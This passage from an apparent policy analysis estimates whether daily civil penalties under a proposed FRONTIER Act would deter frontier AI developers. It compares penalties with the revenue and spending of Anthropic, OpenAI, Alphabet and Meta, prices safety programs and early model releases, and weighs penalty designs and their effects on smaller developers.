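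OpenAI's figures come from people who have seen its documents. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. About $19 billion of that spending went to research and development, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026).

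Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta don't report their frontier AI finances separately. For 2025, Alphabet reported revenue of about $403 billion and capital spending of about $91 billion, and Meta reported about $201 billion and $72 billion. Their capital spending also pays for data centers that run search, advertising and other services.

| Developer | Revenue per day | Spending per day | $1 million as a share of revenue | $1 million as a share of that spending |
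|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $1.1 billion | $250 million (capital spending) | 0.09% | 0.4% |
| Meta, 2025 | $551 million | $198 million (capital spending) | 0.18% | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | $184 million | $107 million (computing and infrastructure) | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI, third quarter 2026 | $109 million | $227 million (all adjusted costs, estimated) | 0.9% | 0.4% |
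| Smallest "very large" developer | $4.6 million | $9.1 million (AI development) | 22% | 11% |
| Smallest "large" developer | $46,000 | $913,000 (AI development) | 2,190% | 110% |

The last two rows divide the FRONTIER Act's three-year thresholds evenly across the three years. A penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. A developer that barely qualifies as large spends an average of only $333 million a year on AI, and its annual revenue might be as low as $17 million.

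These shares rise when a developer commits several violations at once. A developer that had not implemented its framework, had no auditor, had skipped reports on two new models and had failed to report an incident could owe up to $5 million a day, or $1.8 billion a year. That is 2.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, and about five and a half times what the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer spends on AI. Courts have often assessed far less than the maximum.

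Reported losses are a poor guide to what a developer could pay. OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. But Cailian Press attributes about $30 billion of that loss to a non-cash charge for the rising value of investors' stakes. A similar charge explains most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If an AI law required courts to consider a company's ability to pay, they would learn more from its cash. Anthropic ended September with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay $1 million a day for 400 years.

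OpenAI is less able to absorb the penalties. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Even so, a full year of penalties would add less than 1 percent to the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026.

### What a safety program might cost

None of the four companies regularly publishes what it spends on safety. The number of safety staff becomes public mostly when people leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of human-level AI, and that departures had reduced this to about 16. Any such count depends on how safety work is defined, since many other employees work on security or on filtering dangerous requests.

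The $73 million program in the running example is therefore an assumption, but salaries offer a rough check on it. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus stock. At that salary, $73 million would pay 100 people for a year and leave $17.5 million for audits and equipment.

Computing could cost far more than staff. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, $73 million pays for about 16 hours of computing. If a law required the company to devote 1 percent of its computing to safety tests and monitoring, that computing alone would cost about $395 million a year, or nearly $1.1 million a day. Paying a $1 million daily penalty would then be cheaper than complying, even if the company were certain to be caught.

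A safety function can also cost revenue by turning customers away. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $6 million to $8.5 million a day. Most of these breaches probably have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but a developer that had to find and remove violators could lose more revenue each day than it would pay in penalties under the FRONTIER Act for not looking for them.

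### What releasing a model 30 days earlier is worth

Suppose that required safety tests take a month and can start only once a model is finished. A developer that skips them can release the model 30 days earlier. New models matter to sales. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to demand for its newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, blames Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly on models that compared poorly with rivals'.

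Anthropic's growth allows a rough estimate of what the month is worth. Its average daily revenue rose from $127 million in the second quarter to $184 million in the third, an increase of about $630,000 per day. A company 30 days behind on that path would take in about $19 million less each day. If it caught up after one quarter, it would have lost about $1.7 billion in revenue. Subtracting computing costs at the third-quarter ratio of costs to revenue leaves about $720 million. Price changes, new customers and extra computing capacity also affect growth, so this estimate assumes that the new model accounts for half. The 30 days are then worth about $360 million, or $12 million per day of delay.

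This estimate depends on a guess and could easily be off by a factor of two. If Anthropic had already paid for the computing, for instance, it would keep more of the extra revenue, and the figure would be about $29 million a day. Anthropic's spending offers some support for a large figure. The company bought $5 billion of computing in the third quarter under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than long-term ones. If a fifth of the $5 billion was a premium for getting the capacity quickly, Anthropic paid about $11 million a day to avoid waiting.

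The next table applies the earlier detection formula with a five-year look-back period. The developer would pay for about 63 percent of violation days at a detection rate of 0.2 and 97 percent at a rate of 0.7. The last two columns show how large a daily penalty the developer would have to expect, after any settlement, for complying to be cheaper.

| What the developer does | Gain per day of violation | Daily sum needed, detection rate 0.2 | Daily sum needed, detection rate 0.7 |
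|---|---|---|---|
| Goes without the $73 million program; release dates unaffected | $200,000 | $316,000 | $206,000 |
| Does the same for a year and releases one model 30 days earlier | $1.2 million | $1.9 million | $1.2 million |
| Does the same permanently and releases every model 30 days earlier | $4.1 million | $6.5 million | $4.3 million |
| Releases one model 30 days early and runs the tests afterwards | $12 million | $19 million | $12 million |

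A penalty of $1 million a day could persuade a leading developer to staff a function that doesn't delay its products, but not to delay a product until its tests are finished. The violation in the last row is the hardest to deter because it lasts only 30 days, so the penalty is at most $30 million, while the company gains $360 million.

A well-organized team can run many tests during training, so a month of testing need not add a month of delay. Better detection would help in the first three rows, but in the last row the penalty would be far too low even if detection were certain.

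Much of the $360 million is probably business that one developer would win from another. If every developer waited a month, each would lose less than by waiting alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow its development unless its competitors do too. A legal duty can coordinate a delay, but each developer still gains by breaking it while the others obey, so the penalty has to exceed that gain.

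### How to set the rate

A flat rate is simple and gives clear notice, but it becomes a weaker deterrent as companies grow. A penalty of $1 million a day would have been 6.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5 percent a year later. Inflation adjustments of 2 or 3 percent a year would not have noticeably changed that decline.

A penalty of 2 percent of daily revenue would be slightly above the rate Microsoft paid in its interoperability case. Anthropic would owe $3.7 million a day, OpenAI $2.2 million and Alphabet $22 million, but the smallest large developer would owe only about $900. Revenue is a poor measure of the danger posed by a company that trains powerful models and sells almost nothing.

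Revenue also depends on accounting. Dina notes that Anthropic's revenue includes what its cloud partners sell, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. Two developers could therefore sell the same service at the same price and owe different penalties. The FRONTIER Act uses "gross revenues" in its thresholds without defining the term, and this omission would matter much more if gross revenues also determined the size of the penalty.

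Basing the rate on computing or AI development spending ties the penalty more closely to the source of the risk. At 2 percent, the smallest large developer would owe about $18,000 a day, the smallest very large one $183,000 and Anthropic up to $2.1 million. The figure for Anthropic is probably too high, because its reported spending includes computing used to serve customers. The U.S. House of Representatives text includes security and evaluation in development spending, so a penalty based on that definition would rise when a developer spent more on safety. A legislature could avoid this by excluding security and evaluation.

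An escalating penalty might be $250,000 a day for the first 30 days, $1 million a day for the next 60 and $4 million a day after that. A 200-day violation would cost up to $507.5 million, compared with $200 million at a flat $1 million a day. A 30-day violation would cost $7.5 million, compared with $30 million at the flat rate. The lower initial rate suits a company that has made an honest mistake and is hiring people to fix it, but it makes an early release even more profitable.

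The best maximum daily penalty would probably be the larger of $100,000 or 4 percent of a developer's daily spending on AI development. A penalty of $100,000 a day would be enough to make the smallest company that counts as a large developer fund a $10 million incident-response function. If that company held out all year, it would owe about 11 percent of its yearly AI budget. Anthropic would owe up to $4.3 million a day, about the sum needed in the third row of the table at the higher detection rate. If courts assessed only a fifth of the maximum, as they did in some of the pollution cases, the percentage would have to be about five times as high.

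No plausible daily rate would deter the early release. A law could instead forbid the release until the tests are done, or make the developer hand over what the untested model earned. The second option is fairly practical because developers bill many customers by how much they use each model. Sacra reports that such charges made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Courts would still have to divide up the revenue from subscriptions that cover several models.

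### How a developer might respond

When the program doesn't delay anything, funding it is the obvious response. It would cost $73 million a year, about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and executives might approve it just to avoid the embarrassment of a penalty.

A developer has more reason to fake a safety program when a real one could stop a launch. Producing only the $5 million set of documents from the earlier example saves the developer $68 million a year in running costs. It also saves the $360 million if nobody named in the documents ever objects to a release. Auditors should therefore look hardest at the functions that can delay a product, because developers gain the most by faking those.

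Litigation is cheap compared with the penalty. If a year's violation drew the full $365 million and a legal challenge cost $20 million, the challenge would pay for itself if it reduced the penalty by 5.5 percent. The daily count discourages a developer from leaving the safety program unstaffed during the case, because losing after two years could cost another $730 million. A sensible developer would staff the program and dispute the penalty for past days.

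A rich developer could also pay the penalty instead of complying. Microsoft did so for 675 days when its position in the server market was at stake. At $1 million a day, paying makes financial sense for Anthropic whenever the required function would reduce its profit by more than that, for example by using 1 percent of the company's computing.

Moving research abroad looks less promising. The House text covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and counts the revenue and spending of affiliates together, so a developer that trained its models in another country and sold them to Americans would probably remain covered. Long contracts also make it hard for the leading companies to move. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic has $630 billion in infrastructure contracts and cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. But if a foreign company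 had no American assets, the government might win a penalty against it and never collect the money.

Only smaller companies can realistically stay below the threshold. Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter is nearly $10 billion, the amount a developer must spend over three years to count as "very large." But a company approaching $1 billion might limit its spending, because crossing that threshold would require it to hire an auditor and implement a framework.

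A developer could more easily avoid the requirement through the revenue test, because it must exceed both thresholds to count as large. One that spent $5 billion on AI but earned less than $50 million would need no framework. This is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Congress could close the gap by letting high spending alone qualify a developer as large.

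### What investors notice

In July 2019, news broke that Facebook would pay a fine of about $5 billion, one of the largest ever imposed on a technology company, to settle a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission. Its shares rose nearly 2 percent that day. The company had already warned investors of a fine of up to that size, and the settlement left its advertising business largely intact.

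Growth restrictions have worried investors more than fines have. Wells Fargo's shares fell about 9 percent on the first trading day after the Federal Reserve capped its assets in February 2018, although the American market as a whole fell about 4 percent that day. TD Bank's shares fell about 5 percent in Toronto when American authorities announced its fines and asset cap in October 2024. The bank had already set aside roughly the full amount of the fines, so investors were probably reacting mainly to the cap. These two cases are consistent with investors caring more about future growth than about a one-off payment, but they are too few to prove it.

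John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied a larger sample, of financial firms that British regulators had penalized. On average, damage to the firms' reputations cost shareholders about nine times as much as the fines and compensation. But reputations suffered only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not when it had harmed third parties. The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be third parties, so a penalty for an unstaffed incident-response team might hardly affect a developer's share price.

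A missing safety program could also cost a developer customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing bills are fixed. Its five largest customers supplied about 21 percent of third-quarter revenue, or an average of $7.7 million a day each. If one of them left because of a finding that Anthropic lacked a working safety program, the lost revenue would be several times the daily penalty. A law that made such findings public would add this pressure at little cost to the government.

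For a developer of this size, even a small change in share price outweighs the penalty. Anthropic was aiming to list at a value of $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost its shareholders $14 billion, about the same as 38 years of penalties at $1 million a day.

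Shareholders might have limited power to act on their displeasure. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the board. The directors must also balance shareholders' profits against the public benefit. Outside investors can sell their shares but can't easily replace the executives. OpenAI, which needs to keep raising money to cover its losses, may have to listen to investors more closely.

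### Research budgets and smaller rivals

There is a real risk that daily penalties would take money away from safety research at the smallest large developer, which would lose 60 percent of a year's AI budget to a $200 million penalty and might cut research before product development. Critics can make this objection much less plausibly about Anthropic or Google, which could each pay $200 million without having to cut safety research.

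Developers may find it harder to spare skilled staff than money. If an auditor demanded a 20-person on-call team, a developer might fill it with researchers taken off more valuable work. The law could reduce this problem by letting developers use trained operations staff or a shared outside service instead, as long as they passed the same drills.

Developers don't always honor voluntary safety budgets. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported the next year, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that it never received anything close to that amount. A penalty for breaking published commitments would have protected the team's budget, but it might also have discouraged OpenAI from publishing the commitment.

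If a fine is large relative to a small developer's means, a court could suspend part of it on condition that the company spend the money on safety. The spending would have to go beyond what the law already required. Otherwise, a developer that skipped the program for a year could cover part of its penalty by buying the program it was already required to have.

Some evidence supports the worry about entrenching large companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after Europe's main privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors. The vendor market became about 17 percent more concentrated, and Google gained share. The effect faded later that year. That law applied to companies of every size, but the FRONTIER Act exempts developers below its thresholds from the framework and audit duties.

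Among developers above the thresholds, a flat rate does favor the largest companies. A $73 million program would cost the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer 22 percent of its yearly AI spending, and the penalty for not having one would exceed its entire yearly AI spending. The company would probably have to sell itself, stop training frontier models or find an investor willing to cover the risk. The same penalty would be negligible for a buyer like Google or Meta.

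Setting the penalty rate by a developer's spending removes most of the imbalance between large and small developers, and letting smaller developers use shared tests would reduce the cost of complying. Smaller developers would still be at some disadvantage, because a company needs a minimum number of people to answer alerts at night whether it trains one model or ten. A company that can't afford that team can still train a dangerous model, so exempting it entirely would protect competition but put the public at risk.

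The gap between penalties and budgets keeps growing. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If Congress sets a $1 million penalty in a law that takes effect in 2028, the developers it targets may by then spend that much in a few minutes.
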